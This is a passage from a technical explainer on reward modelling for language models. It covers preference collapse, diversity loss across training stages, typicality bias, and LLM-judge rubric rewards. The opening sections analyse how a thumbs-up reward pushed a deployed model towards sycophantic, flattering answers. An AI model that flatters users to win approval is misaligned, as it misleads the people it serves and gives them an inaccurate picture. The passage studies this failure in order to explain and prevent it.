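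An invented example shows how this can happen even when no single reward is new or extreme. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. If the thumbs reward has half the weight of the main one, the candid answer still leads by 0.1. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer leads by 0.3, and training moves the model towards it. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights. It also did not report a run without the thumbs reward, so its account of the cause is a considered judgement rather than an experimental result. The company also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors.

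Even a perfectly accurate model of thumbs-up clicks would have rewarded flattery, because people click thumbs-up on flattering responses. More comparisons of the same kind would have made the reward model fit this bias more closely, and the models in an ensemble would have shared it. A KL penalty could have limited how far the trained model moved from the reference model, but flattery is common in ordinary text, so it adds little KL divergence.

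The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of these results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. It later promised to add one that did, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results are good.

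## What does a reward model lose when people disagree about what is good?

Thumbs-up ratings misled OpenAI because so many users favored flattering answers. On subjective tasks, users also disagree about which answer is better. A reward model reduces their choices to one score per answer, which reflects how large the majority was but not who disagreed or why.

### Mistakes and tastes look the same in the data

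Suppose 1,000 readers each compare a plain condolence letter with a formal one, and 700 choose the plain one. The other 300 may also have preferred the plain letter and clicked the wrong one by mistake, or they may prefer formal letters. The formal letter is worse for everyone in the first case, but better for 300 people in the second. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the counts, so the reward model scores the plain letter higher by the same amount in both cases.

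Agreement rates don't distinguish carelessness from differences in taste either. If 70% of choices favour one answer, two readers picked at random make the same choice 58% of the time in both cases (0.7² + 0.3²). Asking the same reader twice does distinguish them. A careless reader repeats the first choice only 58% of the time, if the slips are independent, while a reader with a settled taste nearly always repeats it. This check requires repeating questions and recording who answered them. Collecting more labels per pair averages out careless errors, but where tastes differ, it only measures the split more precisely.

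### How a 70:30 split becomes one style

For the reward model to predict a 70% chance of choosing the plain letter, that letter's score must be higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Inserting this gap into the formula for the optimal policy gives the odds of a plain letter against a formal one:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{plain})}{\pi^*(\text{formal})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{plain})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{formal})}\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

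If the starting model writes both equally often, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the readers' 70:30 split. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises that ratio to the tenth power, which makes the odds about 4,784 to 1. The table shows the share of plain letters for three sizes of majority, again from an even start.

| Readers who prefer the plain letter | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
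| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The reward model is exactly right about the readers in every cell, so a better one would not help, as it would with overoptimisation.

GRPO's rescaling of rewards can discard even the size of the majority. If half the letters in a group are plain, half are formal, and they differ in nothing else, the plain ones get an advantage of +1 and the formal ones get −1, whether 51% or 99% of readers prefer the plain ones.

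Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They also describe a second distortion, which comes from the starting model. If that model writes the formal letter 90% of the time, the optimal model at $\beta = 1$ writes the plain letter only 21% of the time, although 70% of readers want it. Starting models this lopsided seem to be common. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text.

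Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, whose average is the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which gives a 70:30 split whatever the starting model. Since this would also give some probability to gibberish, they keep the usual penalty for answers that are very improbable under the starting model. The mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. But the Llama model's average answer length also grew from 108 to 254, and its reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the closer match did not bring more varied text by that measure. Matching also makes sense only if the disagreement is one of taste, because if the 30% were mistakes, the policy would learn to reproduce them.

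### How well can one score predict divided readers?

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. It kept creative and everyday prompts that required no technical accuracy. Users had named a winner in 78.8% of the pairs, but when two annotators reread 50 of the pairs, they found both answers acceptable in over 92%.

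Seven published reward models identified the users' choice in 60.0% to 68.7% of the test pairs. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mostly tests correctness, the same models scored 59.0% to 84.1%. Two of them were 12.8 points apart on that benchmark but only 0.2 points apart on the subjective prompts. Models that were better at recognising correct answers were therefore only slightly better at predicting taste.

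Jia, Song and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of any shared preference, and cite other studies in which human labellers agreed on 70 to 80% of pairs. But a model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate. If it always predicts the majority's choice, its accuracy equals the average share of labellers in the majority. When two labellers agree on 70% of pairs, such a model would score 70% if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 82% if every pair splits them in the same proportion. With 80% agreement, the range is 80 to 89%. The best of the seven may therefore have been close to its limit or almost 20 points below it.

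Another of their tests supports the explanation more directly. They asked GPT-4o to write why someone might prefer each answer in a pair, then sorted the reasons into two clusters by meaning. The clusters were unrelated to whether a reason belonged to the winning or the losing answer. Some users had preferred detail, for example, and others brevity. They mention that other researchers use agreement between annotators to select high-quality preference data. On prompts like these, such a filter would remove minority tastes along with careless labels.

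### Which stage of training loses the variety?

If preference training turns majorities into near-certainties, a model's answers to the same prompt should become more alike. They do become more alike, but preference training is not the only cause. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They then train the model on preferences, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

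Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured how varied the answers were after each training stage of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released every intermediate version. They drew ten answers per prompt and measured how unpredictable the tenth was to a separate base model (one that has had only pre-training) given the other nine. Repetitive answers make the tenth easy to predict. They multiplied that unpredictability by a coherence term so that random text doesn't count as varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did a similar study of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, using the average distance in meaning between 16 answers. They compared two versions that went through the same sequence of stages with different data. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers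 directly.

The table gives each stage's change as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The two studies used different measures, so only the pattern within each row is meaningful.

| Model and prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 150 general requests | −32 | −9 | −1 | 58 |
| OLMo 2, 39 prompts chosen to allow varied answers | −23 | −12 | −2 | 63 |
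| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

In every row, the largest loss of variety comes before preference training. For OLMo 2, some of that first drop may be due to formatting, because Khoriaty and colleagues ran the base model on the bare prompt and the later versions with a chat template. For Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data, since Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, which left more for DPO to remove.

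In other studies, the main loss of diversity comes later in training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, cite a controlled comparison from 2024 in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and RLHF reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and that some models produce more varied output than the text they should match.

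Supervised fine-tuning and preference training narrow a model in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning copies the spread of its examples, so it can preserve variety, but repetitive examples make a model repetitive. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites researchers who traced one open model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Preference training can narrow a model even when its data are varied, because it multiplies small differences in score exponentially. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model's prose less varied. When the Olmo developers applied it directly to the base model with checkable rewards, the model kept 93% of its diversity.

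Counting different words is a misleading way to measure how varied a model's stories are. After training, the variety of Think's wording on creative prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, 16 samples from Think amounted to about 2.6 distinct stories, versus 6.9 for the base model.

### A taste for the familiar

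The 70:30 example doesn't specify which style the majority prefers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that it is usually the conventional one. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and the researchers call the resulting tilt in preference data "typicality bias". They measure how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives it, and write the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, as

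$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. With the starting model as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two letters are equally good and the starting model writes one twice as often as the other, training on unbiased preferences leaves the odds at 2 to 1. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 4 to 1. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes them 64 to 1. Typicality therefore decides between equally good letters, which are common when many different letters would do. This favors text like letter D, with its stock phrases.

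The researchers tested for the bias on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, depending on the base model. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, but they can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

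Among equally correct answers, the more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, so some of the measured bias could be sound judgement about quality. In a broader check across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The effect is consistent but sometimes tiny, and one of the datasets was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people.

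### Telling the reward model whose taste to use

One way to handle disagreement is to train a personalised reward model, which scores an answer for a particular user, $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ might be that user's past choices. The preferences of the 300 readers who like formality then no longer add noise to everyone else's scores. However, the model must learn each person's taste from few examples. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a framework for judging when variety is desirable, also warns that fitting a model too closely to a user's expressed beliefs turns personalisation into sycophancy.

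Users can also state what they want. Jia, Song and colleagues trained reward models that read a criterion, such as a preference for concise answers, along with the prompt. Each pair of answers from LMArena appeared twice, with criteria that favoured different answers. Their 4-billion-parameter model chose the favoured answer about 95% of the time, against about 84% for GPT-4.1. When they used it to rank twelve language models, DeepSeek-R1 came first for in-depth analysis and last for conciseness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse.

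That 95% makes the method look better than it is. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after reading both answers, so they fitted the pair much better than anything a user could write in advance. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers removed, added or replaced some criteria, which partly answers this objection. The model also read both answers together. Accuracy fell to about 71% when the researchers trained it with the usual Bradley–Terry loss to score each answer separately, as a standard reward model does. They did not train a policy against these models, leaving that to future work.

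A third approach is to predict the distribution of readers' scores for an answer. A letter that everyone finds adequate can have the same average score as one that half the readers love and half dislike, but the distributions differ. Reinforcement learning still needs one number per answer, so the developer must choose, for example, between the average and the score from the least satisfied group. That choice is a value judgement, and developers who use a single-score reward model implicitly choose the average.

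A model can predict a spread of opinion without writing with that spread. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when instruction-tuned models should have chosen evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* uses the model's ability to describe a distribution by asking for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. This increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across poems, stories and jokes. People rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average was 1.83 with ordinary prompting, 2.93 when the model was only asked for five jokes, and 3.01 when it also gave probabilities, so the probabilities added little. They mattered more for stories, where the averages were 2.74 with ordinary prompting,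 2.76 when the model was only asked for five stories, and 3.06 with probabilities. The method doesn't change the policy, and smaller models sometimes wrote worse with it.

### Rewarding variety directly

Because GRPO compares answers within a group, developers can easily add a reward for differing from the rest. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, did this with ten stories per prompt. An LLM judge labelled each story with one of nine genres, three styles and three tones, and a story earned more when its labels were close to evenly represented in the group. A fourth part of the reward discouraged repeated names:

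$$R_{\text{names}} = (1 - \bar{s})^5$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the share of the other nine stories that contain a given name, averaged over the names in the story being scored. A story whose only name is Elara scores 0.55 if one other story uses it and 0.02 if five do. To earn the diversity reward, a story had to pass basic checks, such as following the prompt and reaching an ending, so the model could not earn it by writing varied nonsense.

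Before this step, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 18 million tokens of fiction and then added back 60% of the difference between the standard instruction-tuned model and the base model. The average diversity reward on test prompts rose from 0.378 for the standard model to 0.705, and results on the quality checks improved too. The stories also became more varied in meaning, which the reward did not measure, going from 42% to 76% of the variety among human stories on the same prompts. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. They gave the model 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.82 and 2.95 for two earlier methods. Its quality score of 4.02 was level with the higher of the two earlier methods' scores.

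Most of the gain depended on the extra fiction. The diversity reward raised the average by only 18.3% when applied directly to the standard model. Once a model has mostly stopped writing unusual stories, reinforcement learning has few of them to reinforce. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add that giving two answers exactly the same reward doesn't protect variety under GRPO, because chance differences in sampling can gradually eliminate one of them.

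The diversity reward is also a proxy. Equal shares of humorous, sombre and neutral stories may suit a prompt about a dragon, but applying the same rule to Anna's request would make a third of the condolence letters humorous.

### When sameness is an improvement

Training should remove some variety. Dhingra argues that questions of fact and safety call for consistent answers, while creative work and the fair representation of different groups call for varied ones. One request can call for both. For example, someone who asks how to manage chronic pain should get the same safe dosages every time, but a range of possible treatments.

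On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all of a model's answers with the variety among its correct ones. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the lost variety was narrowing among correct programs, and the rest came from eliminating wrong ones. On instructions about format, the share from narrowing among correct answers was 83%. Researchers can't make this calculation for stories, because it requires a program that can identify the bad ones. The trained Olmo models lost 63% of their variety on creative prompts, but the trade may have been worthwhile, since an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

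The harm from this collapse also depends on how many drafts each reader sees. In one example, 70% of readers prefer a plain letter, the rest prefer a formal one, and the model can't tell which readers are which. If each reader sees one draft, the collapsed policy, which almost always writes a plain letter, pleases about 70% of them, while a policy that reproduces the 70:30 split pleases only 58%. If each reader sees two drafts, one plain and one formal letter would give everyone something they like, but the collapsed policy would rarely write both.

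## What does a coarse score from an LLM judge hide?

Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge can grade answers without being trained on thousands of human choices. Its grade is often a whole number from 1 to 10 or a list of yes/no verdicts, so many different answers receive the same score. GRPO then updates the policy based on every remaining difference between scores, whether that difference is real or accidental.

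### From verdicts to a reward

In the simplest format, the judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns a number from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. Researchers call this a Likert score, after a scale common in questionnaires.

With a rubric, the judge can instead give a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and the code combines the verdicts into a weighted sum:

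$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The verdict $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfies the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

Suppose a rubric for Anna's letter has four criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used: express sympathy (essential, 1.0), recall something about Martin (important, 0.7), offer specific help (important, 0.7) and avoid self-praise (pitfall, 0.9). Letter D doesn't recall anything about Martin or offer specific help, so it scores 1.9 out of 3.3, or 0.58. Letter B fails only the self-praise criterion and scores 0.73. Letters A and C meet all four criteria and both score 1, although one is warm and the other is stiff.

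Judging a group of 16 answers on eight criteria, one criterion at a time, takes 128 calls to the judge, though Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compute as Teacher* that each call uses little compute because the judge writes only a few tokens. The judge can instead read the whole rubric and give each answer one overall score. This takes only 16 calls, but the judge then weights the criteria itself, and the score doesn't show which ones an answer lost points on.

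Some formats allow finer scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no credit, half credit or full credit on each criterion, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses scores from 0 to 100.

### How a one-point slip becomes a full-sized update

If the judge gives four letters a 4 each, the policy learns nothing from them, even if one is clearly the best. If the marks are 4, 4, 4 and 5, the mean is 4.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three letters and +1.73 for the fourth. Marks of 1, 1, 1 and 10 give the same advantages. A one-point error by the judge therefore causes as large an update as one excellent letter among three terrible ones.

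When one answer in a group of $G$ scores above the rest and the rest all tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, however small the gap. In a group of 16, that is 3.87. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a scoring error. If 16 letters all deserve a 4 and each has an independent 5% chance of getting a 5 instead, 56% of groups will contain at least one mistaken 5. Random errors mainly slow training because they cancel out over many prompts, but errors that favour a particular habit accumulate, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

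If the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, small differences in score produce small advantages. On a ten-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, marks of 4, 4, 4 and 5 give advantages of −0.03 and +0.08. But this doesn't help with ties, which become more common as the policy improves and more of its answers earn full marks. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) therefore monitors for a loss of spread within each group rather than for low scores.

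Ties also occur below full marks. With the weights above, an answer that misses one essential criterion ties with an answer that misses one important and one optional criterion, since 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows that a reward based on a statistical model of the criteria can separate some answers with equal point totals.

Another remedy is to stretch scores that bunch together. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does this for each criterion within a group of answers, with a limit so that the answers don't end up with full credit when they all fail an essential criterion. Stretching helps when the small differences are real, but it enlarges the judge's errors by the same factor.

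### Why mistakes among the best answers cost the most

A judge that confuses bad letters with terrible ones does little harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why. They define an answer's true quality as its percentile among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the reward puts some answers in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answer that the reward places at percentile $u$, the average quality of the optimal policy is

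$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The exponential comes from the formula for the optimal policy, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect ranking gives an average quality of 0.900. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers lowers it only to 0.898, because the optimal policy almost never produces those answers. Reversing the better half lowers it to 0.595. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.3 nats in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the drop in quality.

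Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a reward which ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly comes close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

Their theorem assumes that the reward never ties. A tie is less harmful than a reversal. If the best fifth of answers all get full marks, training can raise average quality to at most the average for that fifth, which is 0.9. But the judge's errors then determine which of those answers the policy produces most often.

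To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues refined rubrics that gave two answers the same score. GPT-4.1 first wrote yes/no criteria from the prompt alone, after being advised that an answer should fail about half of them. It then compared two strong answers and added the features that distinguished them to the rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

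Qwen3-8B-Base was trained with GRPO against each version of the rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table shows each trained model's win rate against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model built on the same base. The last two columns show how often the choice based on the rubric matched GPT-4.1's preference, first for pairs of strong answers and then for pairs of weak ones.

| Rubric | General (win %) | Health (win %) | Finance (win %) | Strong pairs (%) | Weak pairs (%) |
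|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

The strong-pair figures are below 50% partly because ties count as wrong. Refining with one great pair improved accuracy almost entirely on strong pairs, and it raised the win rates more than refining with one good pair did, which fits the theorem. The last row fits less well, since the win rates rose while accuracy on strong pairs fell slightly.

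The unrefined rubrics were a poor reward. Fine-tuning the base model on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave win rates of 35.9% on general prompts and 25.8% on health, better than reinforcement learning with those rubrics. In longer runs on health and finance, models trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the most refined rubrics delayed the decline.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final comparisons, so the win rates measure progress towards that model's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

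### What the rubric adds to an overall mark

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Training with rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, over training with a judge that scored answers directly without a rubric.

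The direct judge and the best rubric method both scored from 1 to 10, so the gain came from what the judge read before scoring, not from a finer scale. The weighted sum can take many more values, but it did no better.

Another experiment shows how much of the benefit came from the reference answers behind the rubrics. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

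| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct mark | 23.9 |
| Direct mark, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric closed 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the worst and best rewards. A rubric written without a reference answer closed about as much. Either one gives the judge a description of what a good answer contains, which is easier to supply for a medical question than for a condolence letter.

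The importance labels contributed little. Models trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics and 34.9% for only the essential criteria. The number of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench tests, so these scores may partly reflect errors it made in both training and testing.

Jayalath and colleagues found a similar advantage for yes/no criteria on HealthBench. For all three models they trained, scoring answers against criteria derived from a reference worked better than asking a judge directly whether an answer matched that reference. They suggest that the direct judgements were too coarse, but they did not test this. The results of Gunjal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that explicit criteria specify what the judge should look for.

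### One rubric, five judges

The choice of judge can matter as much as the rubric. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench. After training, it scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge, so the gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores after training ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

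The researchers then combined two judges in a method they call RaRE. Instead of taking only the mark a judge writes, they read the probability it gives to each mark from 1 to 5. The average of this distribution is a finer rating, and its variance shows how unsure the judge is. Each judge's rating gets a weight of

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

If one judge puts 60% probability on a mark of 4 and 40% on 5, its rating is 4.4 and its weight is 0.81. If the other judge splits its probability evenly between 2 and 5, its rating is 3.5 and its weight is 0.31. The weighted average of the two ratings is 4.15, while a plain average would be 3.95.

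They also drop disputed answers. In the medical runs, if the two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points out of 4, they set the answer's reward to the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so it has no effect on the update.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
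| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

The plain average did worse than the better of its two judges alone, and confidence weighting by itself did worse than either of its judges. Only the versions that dropped disputed answers beat the best single judge. The full method's judge calls cost $4.46 per training run. Using only GPT-4o, a stronger judge, cost $18.42 and produced a model scoring 0.335.

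GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers in these tests. When Liu and colleagues regraded them with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, RaRE still came first with 35.5%, ahead of the DeepSeek-trained model with 33.2%. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, so some of its original score probably came from having the same judge in training and testing.

Other results make the size of the benefit uncertain. Dropping disputed answers while using whole-number marks from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave a score of only 0.295, worse than either judge alone. Scores also changed erratically with the threshold for dropping answers. For Gemini and DeepSeek, on a subset of 1,000 test prompts, dropping 5% of the answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only 2% lowered it to 0.273. This pattern suggests large differences between training runs, which the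 HealthBench confidence intervals do not capture because they come from resampling the test prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers trained each model five times, RaRE's lead of 0.412 to 0.406 was not statistically significant.

Disagreement between judges also isn't always noise. In additional runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the disputed answers. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say they should not. An answer that said the opposite got 4.99 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from DeepSeek. Dropping that answer removed GPT-4o-mini's wrong score from the reward, but also DeepSeek's correct one. If the task were writing condolence letters, dropping disputed answers could remove the letters on which tastes differ.

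### When the same judge changes its verdict

A single judge can also disagree with itself. Suppose a judge says "yes" to half of the letters when asked whether they sound sincere. It may be consistently approving two letters and rejecting two, or it may be guessing each time. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, separate these cases by asking for several verdicts on each answer. If $q$ is the probability that the judge approves a given answer, the variance of a single verdict $v$ is

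$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first term measures stable differences between answers, and the second measures the judge's inconsistency. If a judge always approves two letters and always rejects the other two, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0. If it approves or rejects each letter at random with equal probability, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. With only one verdict per letter, both judges can produce the same results.

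Averaging $K$ verdicts reduces the inconsistency. If stable differences account for a share $\phi$ of the variance in single verdicts, their share in the averages is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}$$

With $\phi = 0.2$, this share is 0.20 for one verdict, 0.56 for five and 0.64 for seven. Yin and colleagues estimate this share for each criterion on each prompt, and drop the criterion from the training reward if the share is unlikely to reach one half. They keep criteria when there is too little evidence to decide, and developers can choose to keep criteria they consider essential.

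During training on HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria gave unstable signals. Dropping unreliable criteria raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 46.2% to 49.7% and that of a 30-billion-parameter policy from 69.7% to 74.3%. The comparison models used rewards averaged over the same number of verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria. Increasing the number of verdicts from five to seven brought almost no improvement.

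Judges are much more consistent on some tasks. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge assessed ten reasoning traces ten times each, and its verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. The sample was small and came from tasks with checkable answers. The measure is also different, since overall agreement can be high even when the judge is inconsistent on a minority of criteria.

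A judge can give stable verdicts that are wrong. When Yin and colleagues made their judge always choose its most probable next token, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length. On subjective tasks, keeping only the criteria that a judge scores consistently could also remove some that matter to readers. "Offers to cover the Thursday shift" would probably be kept, while "sounds as if the writer remembers him" might not, although a reader may care more about the second. Yin and colleagues tested medicine, law, finance and other professional work, where the most important criteria are usually easier to state.

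### Do finer scores carry information?

Scores computed from a judge's probabilities differ for almost every answer, so they break nearly all ties, but the better answer doesn't necessarily get the higher score.

The clearest evidence that a coarse score can hide useful information comes from Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They scored each criterion by the logarithm of the ratio between the judge's probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then compared pairs of answers within each group to check whether the one that truly satisfied more criteria got a strictly higher total score. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this held for every such pair in 75.3% of the groups in one dataset, compared with 31.4% when they used only yes/no verdicts. The test counts ties as failures, which puts yes/no verdicts at a disadvantage. But even if ties caused all of those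 failures, breaking them at random would have fixed at most half of the failed groups, for a total of about 66%. The finer scores therefore carried information about whether answers met the criteria that the yes/no verdicts left out.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, got more mixed results. They trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and scored each criterion by the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". With plain yes/no verdicts, more than a quarter of the answer pairs tied on two tests of instruction following, InfoBench and IFBench. The probability-based scores picked the preferred answer in 98 of the 140 tied pairs on InfoBench, compared with 63 for random scores, but only 68 of the 115 on IFBench, compared with 67 for random scores.

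Jiang and colleagues also stress that the finer scores preserved almost all of the choices that yes/no verdicts already got right, while random scores overturned about half of them. This shows that the finer scores rarely reverse a clear lead, but only pairs that the yes/no verdicts left tied can show whether they add anything. Policies trained with the complete method outscored those trained with the compared methods on a creative writing benchmark. But the researchers did not train a policy with yes/no scores in place of the finer ones, so the result can't be credited to the finer scores.

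Asking the judge to choose from more numbers has helped less than reading its probabilities. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found the best agreement between people and models on 0–5. It allowed fractions on every scale, so it tested the range of numbers rather than the number of steps. When Liu and colleagues replaced their five-point scale with a seven-point one, the trained model's score fell from 0.263 to 0.254. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the judge used more than 90 of the marks between 0 and 100. Preferred answers scored 16 to 19 points higher on average than rejected ones, but 19% to 28% of the marks for rejected answers were still 80 or above. The method therefore ranks answers by firm rules first and uses these marks only to break ties.

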